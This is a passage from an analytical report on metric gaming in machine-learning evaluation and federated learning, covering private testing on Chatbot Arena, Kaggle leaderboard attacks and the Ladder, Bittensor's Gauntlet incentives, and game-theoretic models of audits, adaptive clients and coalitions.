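The simplest way to raise a metric without changing welfare is to try several times and keep the best result. Suppose a company has ten models that would each label 80% of all pictures correctly. A tester scores each model on a separate random sample of 1,000 pictures. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the company publishes only the highest score, it can expect to report about 82%.

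If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. Compared with a baseline of one submission, the metric M rises and welfare W stays the same, so this counts as gaming in Kim and colleagues' sense. Yet every score is genuine, and an audit of the test or the company's training data would find nothing wrong, because the company has not touched either.

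Real models usually differ in quality, so the one with the highest score also tends to be better. If quality and luck vary equally, half the apparent gain is real, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that researchers from several universities launched in 2023. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

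Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined whether the site favoured some companies, using several sources that covered 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 providers. The site's published data appeared to leave out private tests of unreleased models, so from January to March 2025 they also ran a program that asked unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker.

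A company could test many variants and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much any company gained from this. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

They used Cohere's own models to estimate the possible gain. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. A company that could publish only the higher score would gain a few places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. That gap may reflect both luck and a real difference in quality.

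Arena, the site's operator, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also objected to a simulation of the gain from private testing, because the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of the scores. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena estimates the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

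A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. If each vote is like a coin toss against an equally strong opponent whose rating is known, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points.

| Identical variants tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Expected gain after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points |
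| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

A 13-point gain from luck is much smaller than the gain in the simulation, but it could still move a model past several close rivals. Larger gains require variants that differ from each other, and part of those gains comes from answers that voters prefer.

Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If the old votes still count, half the bias remains after the model has received as many new votes as it did in testing. By then, the company may already have had the publicity of a high rank on launch day.

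In its reply, Arena announced preliminary plans to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants and to mark which models it has retired. If a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would also label its model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The plans do not include the ban on withdrawing scores that Singh and colleagues recommended. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has also changed. Its abstract on the NeurIPS conference site attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" and does not name Meta.

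We can't tell from the number of tests why a company ran them. Singh and colleagues note that developers usually end up with several candidate models that are good at different tasks. Meta may have tested 27 variants to find the most useful model, to get a high score by chance, or both.

### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Companies can also learn from the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Old questions are useful for training because many are asked again. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

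To measure the benefit of training on Chatbot Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from the site. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site for which a language model judges the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
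|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. This resembles the Fashion-MNIST experiment, in which nine clients trained on the classes in the public test and neglected the others. However, MMLU does not fully measure welfare either, and the third version may well be the most useful for someone who asks the kinds of questions common on Chatbot Arena.

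Arena points out that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and no human votes. The experiment also shows only that training this way could benefit a company, not that any company did it.

### Publishing only clear improvements

In many machine-learning competitions, entrants submit lists of predicted labels and receive a score after each attempt. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, calculates this public score from some of the hidden labels and uses the rest for the final ranking. An entrant can use the public scores to work out some of the hidden labels without building a useful model.

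Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack for questions with two possible answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50% on the public questions, and then gives each question the most common answer among the kept sets. This majority vote combines the kept sets' small advantages over chance. With 4,000 public questions, 400 random submissions would raise the public score from 50% to roughly 57%. On other questions, the answers would still be no better than guesses.

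The Ladder, a remedy for leaderboard gaming, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score again. It also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is one point and an entrant's best score is 80%. If the next submission scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%. If it scores 82.3%, the leaderboard shows 82%. An attacker therefore learns very little from most attempts.

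In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the attack quickly inflated scores on a system like Kaggle's but barely affected those on the Ladder. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Since that competition had little inflation, the result mainly suggests that the Ladder does not distort rankings when participants are honest.

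The Ladder has a proven guarantee that holds however entrants use past scores to choose their next submission, which is stronger than a guarantee against fixed strategies. Its worst possible error grows roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the attack on the ordinary system creates an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions. A hundred times as many submissions would make the error from the attack ten times larger but barely change the Ladder's worst possible error.

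However, the guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, even with the best choice of margin, the formula ensures with 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 22 percentage points of the true value. The simulations are therefore better evidence for using the Ladder in practice.

The Ladder also does not stop entrants from scoring higher by luck when they submit many times. If one of ten equally good submissions happens to beat the previous best by the required margin, the entrant's score goes up and stays there. Blum and Hardt prove that any fixed test has some unavoidable error that grows with the number of submissions, even when entrants choose all their submissions in advance. An organiser can remove the bias from the winner's score by testing the winning submission again on fresh data.

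Entrants with several accounts can get around some of the protection. When the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, Blum and Hardt's guarantee holds only if nobody competes under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser who expects one person to hold ten accounts would need about ten times as much test data.

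In a federation, the Ladder would make it harder for clients to work out a hidden score by trial and error. It would not stop a client from neglecting rare cases that the test leaves out, because the client's test score would still really improve. It would also delay rewards for honest clients that improve in small steps.

### Paying strangers to train a model

Bittensor is a network that pays people for AI work in its own digital currency, TAO. It is divided into separate markets called subnets, where "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. On one subnet, the company Templar AI organised the training of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could take part without approval or proof of identity.

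Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the system that scored and paid the participants. They include its developers and a co-founder of Bittensor, so their account of its success is an operator's own claim. Scoring works as follows:

1. The system assigns each participant some text, and the participant trains on it and uploads an update.
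2. A validator applies a small part of the update to the model and measures how much the model's error falls on random text.
3. It ranks the participants it has tested in that round and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as an online game rates its players.
4. It measures the fall in error on the participant's assigned text too, and records +1 if the update helped more there than on the random text, or −1 if it helped less.
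5. It multiplies the participant's rating by a running average of these records.

Step 3 is necessary because a single measurement is very noisy. Step 4 is meant to stop participants from copying someone else's update before the deadline, or registering several times and submitting the same work under each name. An honest participant that gets +1 in 70% of tests has an average of 0.4. A copier's update has no special connection with its assigned text, so its average and score should both be near zero.

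A participant might get around this check by copying a good update and adding a little training on its own text. Because step 4 ignores the size of the difference, that little training might be enough to get +1 most of the time, and the copied part would earn a high rating. Lidin and colleagues do not report testing such a mixture. Their simulations covered a participant that used twice as much data, which received a higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind, whose rating dropped.

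The Gauntlet paper also does not report how often participants copied updates or registered several times during the live run. Any count would include only the cases that the validators noticed. The paper acknowledges that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a single enormous update could do damage before the system reacts. Gauntlet therefore scales all updates to the same size before combining them.

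To calculate payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's score, squares the results and divides the money in proportion to the squares. Squaring is meant to make one strong participant earn more than several weak ones run by the same person. If scores above the minimum grow in proportion to computing power, ten processors working together earn 100 units, while ten working separately earn 10 in total. But if scores grow only with the square root of computing power, both arrangements earn 10. The rule therefore discourages splitting only if scores grow faster than the square root of computing power.

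After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 on three standard tests. A model that the operators trained conventionally scored 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. The paid run learned faster in its first half but did not produce a clearly better final model. Lidin and colleagues interpret the faster start as a sign that participants processed more data or tuned their settings for immediate gains. Such tuning would be a mild form of gaming, since Gauntlet pays for the immediate fall in error.

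The two runs also used different training methods, which could explain the same pattern. The operators could only estimate how much text the participants had processed, at 100 to 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), compared with 120 billion in the conventional run. Without a run in which the same participants all behaved honestly, nobody can calculate a Price of Gaming for the network.

### Larger runs and different payment rules

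The same group later used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check on copying, which gives participants a negative score if their update improves the model more on random text than on their assigned text. This makes copying less attractive, but an honest participant can also fail the check by chance, just as audits can record violations against honest clients.

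Covenant-72B's reported score on MMLU is 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and the Meta model 84.3%. If these figures are right, open participation did not ruin the model. The figures do not show that participants were honest, because a model can perform well even if some payments went to people who contributed little.

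*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a technical primer for another Bittensor project, describes validators that monitor randomly chosen participants and check their work by trying to reproduce it. Participants do not know when they are being monitored, and they receive a fixed payment for each unit of work.

The primer claims that this payment rule removes the incentive to game the system between checks. A fixed rate removes the bonus that Gauntlet gives to large participants, but a participant can still save money by faking the work, so deterrence depends on the random monitoring.

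### Who earns the rewards on Bittensor

Bittensor records payments publicly, so outsiders can study who receives them. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they may have a stake in the findings.

Stake is the currency that participants commit to the network, and it gives validators their voting power. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets by stake held about 90% of it, and the top 1% by earnings received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake and could have controlled the scoring by cooperating. One person can own many wallets, so control may be more concentrated than this.

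Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. However, they measure performance with a trust score, which depends on validators' opinions and does not directly measure how useful a miner's work is. If validators misjudge the work, a weak correlation between trust scores and rewards could be harmless.

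Validators can also game the system. Bittensor pays them more when their scores agree with those of other validators, weighted by stake, so a validator can earn money by copying others' scores without testing any models. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, since July 2024 the network has kept scores encrypted for a period before revealing them to prevent this. But if the ranking of miners changes slowly, copying scores that have already been revealed may work almost as well as copying current ones.

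Lui and Sun's records end just before a major change in how Bittensor divides rewards among subnets. A later change tied rewards to net investment, according to *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, a BTC-ECHO article on the network after its first cut in currency issuance in December 2025. Subnets that lose capital receive nothing, and rewards have concentrated on a few leading subnets, including Templar. Net investment reflects what investors expect to gain from a subnet, which may have little to do with the quality of its models.

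The operator of a network can also influence rewards. After the 72-billion-parameter run, the company behind it, by then called Covenant AI, left Bittensor. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that its founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control than the network's public image suggested. Covenant AI said its subnets' rewards had been suspended. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. Most of the models above assume the server applies its announced rules. If the allegations are true, a model of this network would need to treat the operator as another participant with its own interests.

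### Hospitals, banks and drug companies

None of the federated learning studies described above observed a hospital, bank or drug company gaming a metric. Malkani used records from real hospitals, but the hospitals made no decisions in the experiments. The evidence from Chatbot Arena and Bittensor may not apply to such institutions. Members of a medical consortium know each other and usually sign contracts, so a hospital that cheats risks more than an anonymous account does.

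Outsiders would also find it harder to notice cheating in a consortium. Bittensor's payments are public and anyone can query the models on Chatbot Arena, but a consortium may keep its scores and audits private. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that consortium members behave honestly. Suspicious behaviour could also be hard to interpret, because a hospital that leaves out scans of rare diseases may be gaming the test or protecting patients who would be easy to identify.

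An operator could estimate how much gaming it misses by asking a trusted member to game the metric in secret. If the usual checks detect 6 of 20 such attempts, they miss 70%, so three detected cases among the other members would suggest about ten in total. This estimate assumes that real gamers are as easy to detect as the trusted member. If they have learned to avoid the checks, the true number is higher.

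## What modelling adaptive participants would require

A hospital that pays a fine may train differently afterwards, but a model with fixed strategies can't represent that change. Kim and colleagues formally define a strategy as a function from the public history of scores and sanctions to an action, which allows for such changes, but their simulator makes little use of this. Modelling adaptive clients would require several further decisions.

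| Addition | What the researcher must decide |
|---|---|
| Observation | Whether a client sees its own score, other clients' scores or only the shared model |
| Memory | How many past rounds influence its next choice |
| Learning rule | How it turns past results into that choice |
| Horizon | How much it values next year's payments compared with this month's |
| Server's reaction | Whether audits, tests and payments change in response to clients |

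Modelling the first two rows takes slightly more than public history. Kim and colleagues also describe clients as acting on signals the server sends to each of them separately, so a client that has privately worked out its hidden score needs its own memory.

### The inspection game

The server's reaction can overturn the usual reasoning about sanctions. Suppose a client gains 0.2 per round by gaming and pays a sanction of 0.8 if the server audits it in that round. An audit costs the server 0.1. Catching a gaming client is worth 0.5, because the server can then discard an update that would have done 0.5 of harm. (These numbers are illustrative.)

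No pair of fixed choices by the server and client is stable. If the server always audits, the client does best to be honest, and the audits then waste money. If the server stops auditing, the client again does better by gaming. Tsebelis (1989) describes the same cycle between police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*.

In the only equilibrium, the server and the client both randomize. The client is indifferent between gaming and honesty when 0.8 × (audit rate) = 0.2, so the server audits 25% of the time. The server is indifferent about auditing when 0.5 × (gaming rate) = 0.1, so the client games 20% of the time.

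If the sanction doubles to 1.6, an audit rate of 12.5% is enough to make the client indifferent, so audits halve. The gaming rate stays at 20% because it depends on the server's costs and benefits, which have not changed. The server spends less on audits, but uncaught gaming rises from 15% to 17.5% of rounds, so the total cost stays at 0.1 per client per round. Lowering the cost of an audit to 0.05 would help more, because gaming would fall to 10%.

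Tsebelis argues that people who expect heavier penalties to reduce crime mistakenly assume that the police do not respond to what potential offenders do. The sanction thresholds discussed earlier also take the audit rate as given. As indirect support, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This support is weak, since inconclusive data are also compatible with a modest deterrent effect.

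The result depends on the server cutting back its audits when clients behave better. If a consortium's contract fixes the number of audits, a larger sanction could work as the simple threshold suggests.

### Three ways to learn

The equilibrium describes where behaviour might settle, but not how clients and server would get there. Under best response, a simple learning rule, each side takes the action that would have been best against the other's last action. In the inspection game, this rule makes the two sides' actions cycle.

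| Round | Client | Server | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Games | Does not audit | 0.5 |
| 2 | Games | Audits | 0 |
| 3 | Trains honestly | Audits | 0 |
| 4 | Trains honestly | Does not audit | 0 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. The client games in half of all rounds rather than a fifth. Its payoffs over the cycle are 0.2, −0.6, 0 and 0, an average of −0.1 per round. It would have earned 0 by being honest throughout. The difference of 0.1 per round is its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action.

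A no-regret learner adjusts its behaviour so that its average regret shrinks towards zero, for example by gradually shifting towards actions that would have given better results in the past. If everyone learns like this, the long-run record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which nobody would have done better on average by sticking to one action, given what the others did.

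In the inspection game, only one pattern meets this condition, with 20% gaming and 25% audits. No-regret learners therefore reach the equilibrium rates on average, although their behaviour may keep fluctuating from round to round. Other games have many such patterns. In the earlier example of clients deciding whether to join, the condition would hold if participation stayed at 20%, stayed at 80% or alternated between the two. An operator could therefore infer very little about welfare from knowing that clients have no regret.

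Reinforcement learning requires less of the client, which tries actions and repeats those that earned high rewards. More elaborate versions also learn which actions lead to high rewards later. When several clients learn this way, there is no general guarantee of what behaviour they will end up with, because each one's surroundings change as the others learn.

Luck can determine whether an adaptive client keeps gaming. Suppose the server audits 10% of the time, too rarely to make gaming unprofitable. A client starts by gaming and continues only while its average payoff from gaming is above zero. If an audit catches it in any of its first three attempts, the average falls below zero and the client stops gaming permanently. This happens to 27% of clients. Perfectly rational clients would all keep gaming.

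### A Price of Gaming without a steady state

Kim and colleagues allow long-run welfare to be either a steady-state value or a discounted average, in which later rounds count for less. In the four-round cycle, welfare never settles, so there is no steady-state PoG. If honest clients would produce welfare of 1 in every round, the PoG is 50% in one of the four rounds and zero in the others.

An average over time is the obvious replacement:

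PoG = 1 − (average welfare when clients can game) / (average welfare when all are honest)

For the cycle, this gives 12.5%. But an average over only the last ten rounds, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, would be 10% or 15%, depending on where the run stopped. With discounting, the result also depends on where the cycle starts. If each round counts 80% as much as the one before, the PoG is 16.9% when the bad round comes first and 8.7% when it comes last.

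The PoG also depends on how clients learn. No-regret learners game in 20% of rounds and escape an audit in three quarters of those, so their long-run PoG is 7.5%. A researcher who reports a single PoG for adaptive clients should therefore state the clients' learning rule, or report the highest PoG over a stated range of learning rules and starting points.

Kim and colleagues define a worst-case PoG, but only over equilibria, which leaves out cycles. Extending it to coarse correlated equilibria would cover no-regret learners but not the clients that respond to the last round, whose loss is larger. For a diagnostic model, the worst single round may also be worth reporting separately, since patients misdiagnosed in that round don't benefit from a good average.

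### Commitment and the order of play

A server can avoid the inspection game by committing to an audit rate in advance. If clients believe it will audit slightly more than 25% of the time, gaming loses them money and they stop. The server then spends 0.025 per client per round on audits, a quarter of its cost without commitment. With commitment, doubling the sanction also helps the server, because it halves the audits needed.

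*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces this field back to studies of arms control in the 1960s and describes an inspector that becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Tsebelis also considers police who move first and finds no improvement, but his police can reduce enforcement once drivers obey the law, so they have not committed to a strategy.

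A federated server would have the same incentive to stop auditing, because once gaming stops, every audit costs 0.1 and finds nothing. The server could commit itself to auditing by paying an outside auditor in advance, or by choosing whom to audit with random numbers that clients can check. Clients also have some evidence from their own audit histories, since a client has only a 0.3% chance of going 20 rounds without an audit if the server keeps its promise.

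Publicly committing to an audit rate deters gaming better than leaving clients to learn the rate by experience. Suppose each client remembers its last ten rounds and games if the server audited it in two or fewer of them. With a true audit rate of 26%, about half of the clients would game just because they happened to see few audits. The server would have to audit each client in half of the rounds to bring this down to 5%.

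Commitment also fails when the audits run out. Von Stengel describes a version of the game with a limited number of inspections, in which a committed inspector can induce legal behaviour only while some remain. If a server has ten audits a year and clients can count them, they can game safely after the tenth. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies an inspector that can check at most one of two agents in each period and wants to minimise violations over time. In the example above, one randomly assigned audit per round would deter three clients but not five, since each of the five would be audited only 20% of the time.

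von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader, who commits to a strategy first, gets an equilibrium payoff at least as high as it could get in equilibrium if both sides moved simultaneously. Whether patients benefit depends on what the leader wants. For example, an audit firm that received 0.5 for each catch and bore none of the harm from gaming would do best to audit slightly less than 25% of the time, so that every client would game and it would catch almost a quarter of them.

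*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker that updates a model while the people it judges adapt to it. How often each side changes can decide which one leads, with the slower side leading. If the model stays in place for months, people respond to it as it stands. If the decision-maker retrains it every few hours, people who change their behaviour once a week have to anticipate how the model will react. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares and then returned.

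They prove that both sides can prefer the people to move first. Suppose people can shift a feature that a model uses for prediction by up to two units. If the model moves first, people shift the feature by two, and the best model gives it much less weight. If the people move first, they shift it by only one, because a larger shift would reduce the feature's weight too much. With the feature's true effect set to 1, having the people move first instead of the model lowers the model's error beyond unavoidable noise from 0.4 to 0.25 and raises the people's gain from 0.4 to 0.5.

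The inspection game has the opposite result for the server. (This comparison is not in the paper.)

| Order of play | Gaming | Audits | Welfare lost | Server's total cost | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move together | 20% | 25% | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Server commits first | 0% | Just over 25% | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Client first, server reacts | Just under 20% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

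In the last row, the client games the metric just rarely enough that an audit would not be worth its cost. A server that adjusts its audit rate after every round could therefore do worse than one that keeps the same rate for a year. However, one hospital among many has little reason to hold back, because its restraint barely affects how often the server audits. Clients can lead in this way only if they are few or act together.

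### Cooperation in repeated games

In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objects that Tsebelis should have modelled a repeated game. When the same parties meet many times, each can reward or punish the others for past actions. This may matter more for hospitals in a federation than for drivers, because the hospitals know who their partners are.

*Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) applies this idea to free-riding. In each period, such as a month, every client chooses how many of its records to use, weighing accuracy against computing costs. In a single period, clients that value accuracy highly relative to their costs use all their data, at most one client uses part of its data, and the rest use none.

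Zhang and colleagues then look for an arrangement that turns as many free-riders as possible into contributors and leaves every client better off than in the single-period equilibrium. Any client could still save money by cheating for a month. The arrangement therefore includes a threat that if anyone cheats, everyone returns to the selfish equilibrium forever. A client keeps cooperating if its discount factor, the value it puts on next month's costs relative to this month's, is at least

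(cost of cooperating − cost when cheating) / (cost after cooperation ends − cost when cheating)

Suppose a client's monthly cost is 10 if everyone cooperates, 8 if it alone cheats and 12 after cooperation ends. Cheating lowers its cost by 2 for one month and raises it by 2 in every later month. The threshold is (10 − 8)/(12 − 8) = 0.5, so the threat of ending cooperation deters any client that values next month at least half as much as this one.

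The simulations use a discount factor of 0.8. The number of free-riders falls from 137 to one with 200 clients, and the amount of data used rises by 82% with 181 clients. These are the best results, and they come from unusually large federations. The extra data may also be of little use, because each client holds 10,000 pictures drawn at random from the same 60,000 handwritten digits. If the clients draw independently, the 61 that contribute without cooperation already hold practically every picture between them, but the accuracy formula counts further copies as new data.

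The threat of punishment also works only if participants expect the collaboration to continue. If everyone knows which month is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that month, because no punishment can follow. Since everyone will cheat in the last month regardless, cheating in the month before also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. It holds here because the single-period game normally has only one equilibrium. The model therefore doesn't fit a research consortium with a fixed end date well, unless its members expect to work together again.

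Zhang and colleagues assume that clients report their updates truthfully, that the server can verify contributions, and that clients know how much data the others used. So their model covers open free-riding but not gaming. In it, a hospital that drops its rare cases and submits a high-scoring update would look like a cooperating partner.

If the server can only guess who cheated, permanent punishment is dangerous. If ten honest hospitals each have a 1% chance per month of being falsely accused, cooperation has a 70% chance of ending within a year. A shorter punishment would be safer. In the example above, a client with a discount factor of 0.8 loses 1.6 from one month of punishment and 2.88 from two, so two months are enough to outweigh the 2 it saves by cheating.

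### How hidden tests leak

A fixed-strategy model can treat a hidden test as permanently hidden. Clients that remember past scores can learn what the test contains, at a rate that depends on how much each score reveals.

Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Learning the answer to each question can take one bit of information. An exact score has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits, and a client needs at least about 100 rounds to learn all the answers. If the server reveals only which of eight bands the score falls in, the minimum rises to 334 rounds. Real attacks would probably take longer, but a client doesn't need every answer to profit.

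In the earlier hidden-test example, a gaming client that scores 1.2 on the public test and 0 on the hidden one earns 0.72 when the public test has 60% of the weight, while an honest client earns 1. Suppose the gaming client also scores 1.2 on the part of the hidden test it has worked out. Once it knows 60% of that test, it earns 1.2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or about 1.01, so gaming is once more the better strategy even though the operator has not changed the policy.

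Drawing new questions every round slows this down. If the test stays the same, a client that corrects one answer immediately sees its score rise by 0.1 points. If the server draws 1,000 new questions every round, a score of 80% also varies by chance by about 1.3 points, as in the leaderboard example. The client would then need more than a thousand comparisons to be reasonably sure of a 0.1-point improvement. The Ladder also helps by hiding small changes.

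Replacing the test questions makes the answers clients have learned useless, but clients can still use what they know about the test's coverage. If every new batch comes from a pool without rare diseases, clients can learn that rare diseases don't matter for their pay. A dynamic model would therefore need to track knowledge of specific answers separately from knowledge of what the test covers.

### Data and experiments

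To estimate how clients learn, researchers would need a record of what the server told each client in each round, what the client did, and any payment, audit or sanction that followed. They would also need to know when the rules changed and when clients learned of the changes. They could not estimate how clients learn from the shared model's scores alone.

If nobody in a federation cheats, even good records may not settle the main question of whether a hospital is honest by habit or because it fears retaliation, since both kinds of hospital behave identically. Researchers could tell them apart only by observing how they behave when the threat weakens, for example as the federation approaches its end date.

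Researchers can tell some of the models apart by changing the sanction, provided they record audits as well as gaming. For example, the server could double the sanction in the inspection game and track both rates.

| Model | Gaming | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed types and a fixed audit rate | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Both sides adapt | Unchanged | Fall by half |
| Clients adapt, server keeps its old audit rate | Falls to zero | Unchanged |

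The gaming rate alone would not distinguish the first two rows. Timing also matters, because gaming could fall soon after the change and return as the server relaxes its audits. If a study stopped after a few months, that temporary fall would look like lasting deterrence.

A controlled comparison would be more convincing. An operator could announce different audit rates to randomly chosen groups of clients and compare how often they game. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gaming rate from 20% to 10% at the usual significance level, the operator would need about 200 observations in each group. If it can observe gaming only through audits, and it audits a quarter of the clients each month, the experiment would require about 1,600 client-months. That would take ten hospitals 13 years, so a single medical federation is too small for this experiment. Open training networks with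 many participants might be large enough.

Laboratory experiments could supply part of the missing evidence more quickly. Researchers could pay people to manage simulated hospitals, let them choose which records to use and vary how much feedback they receive. They could then fit learning rules to some of the rounds and test which rule best predicts each person's next choice in the rest. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from a hospital's data department, but the experiment would at least show how many rounds pass before people forget an audit.

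Simulations should include clients that can discover new ways to game the metric, not just choose from a list. In research on attacks against machine-learning systems, attackers who adapt to a particular defence often break it even when it has withstood standard attacks.

Leakage would be easier to measure in a working federation. The operator could draw a reserve test from the same pool of questions as the hidden test and never use it for payments or feedback. If scores rise on the hidden test but not on the reserve test, clients are probably learning the hidden questions.

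## What modelling coalitions and Sybils would require

The adaptive clients described so far each decide for themselves. In a real federation, two hospitals with the same owner may agree on what to train on, and one company may run several accounts that the server treats as separate clients. A coalition is a group of clients that choose their actions jointly. A Sybil is one of several identities that the same participant secretly runs. (The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.)

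Kim and colleagues leave coalitions and Sybils out of their simulations. They say their indices would extend to both as long as the metric M and welfare W are well defined, but some of their definitions need to be corrected first.

### The Price of Cooperation

To separate useful cooperation from collusion, Kim and colleagues compare welfare before and after a group of clients changes its behaviour:

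Price of Cooperation = (welfare with the coalition − baseline welfare) / (size of baseline welfare)

Suppose baseline welfare is 0.80. If two hospitals share calibration measurements and welfare rises to 0.84, the Price of Cooperation is +5%. If they instead agree to drop their rare cases and welfare falls to 0.72, the price is −10%. A positive Price of Cooperation is therefore good, unlike a positive Price of Gaming.

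Kim and colleagues also propose judging a policy by the highest and lowest prices that any coalition could produce. The lowest price is not very informative as defined, because all the clients could form a coalition and agree to send random numbers. That would destroy nearly all welfare under almost any policy, so most policies would score about −100%. Kim and colleagues let an operator limit the coalitions it considers, for example by size. Counting only coalitions whose members benefit would be more useful, but this requires a sound test of whether they do.

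### Testing whether a coalition benefits its members

Suppose two hospitals each earn 1 by training honestly. If one of them games alone, its update stands out and it earns 0.95. If both game in the same way, their updates appear to confirm each other and each earns 1.2. (These numbers are not from the paper.)

Kim and colleagues call a coalition "coalition-rational" if no member loses by changing its behaviour and at least one gains. However, their formula tests each member while everyone else, including its partners, stays at the baseline. Each hospital in the example would lose 0.05 by gaming alone, so the coalition fails the test, although both would gain 0.2 by gaming together.

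A coalition can also pass the test when it harms its members. Suppose either hospital would gain 0.1 by buying a set of rare scans alone, but each would lose 0.1 if both bought the same set. Each purchase is tested with the other hospital at the baseline, so the joint plan passes even though it leaves both worse off.

This affects both of the paper's sanction thresholds. Useful cooperation often needs a partner, since a hospital that sends out calibration measurements gains nothing unless it receives some back. Such an exchange isn't rational under the formula, so the threshold meant to protect useful cooperation leaves it out. The threshold for deterring gaming covers only clients that game alone. In the example it is zero, because neither hospital would game alone even without a sanction. If joint gaming raises each hospital's exposure by 0.1, the sanction strength must reach 0.2 / 0.1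 = 2 to deter the pair.

The fix is to compare each member's payoff at the baseline with its payoff when the whole coalition acts. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium, from 1959, extends this comparison to every possible group. A strategy profile is a strong equilibrium if no group can change its behaviour to benefit all its members. Honest training by both hospitals is not a strong equilibrium.

Strong equilibrium can be too demanding because it also counts agreements to deviate that the members would break. Whether the two hospitals would keep their agreement depends on what one of them gets by staying honest while the other games the metric.

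| Hospital's choice | Partner trains honestly | Partner games |
|---|---|---|
| Train honestly | 1 | 1.1 or 1.3 |
| Game | 0.95 | 1.2 |

If the missing payoff is 1.1, both hospitals keep the agreement. If it is 1.3, each does better by staying honest while the other games alone, so the agreement does not hold. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, counts only agreements that no smaller group of members would want to break in turn. By this standard, honest training is stable when the payoff is 1.3 but not when it is 1.1.

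An operator could turn the first case into the second by paying a hospital slightly more than 0.1 to stay honest and report its partner. Competition authorities offer leniency to cartel members for the same reason. The partner's fine should be larger than the reward, or the hospitals could take turns reporting each other and split the profit.

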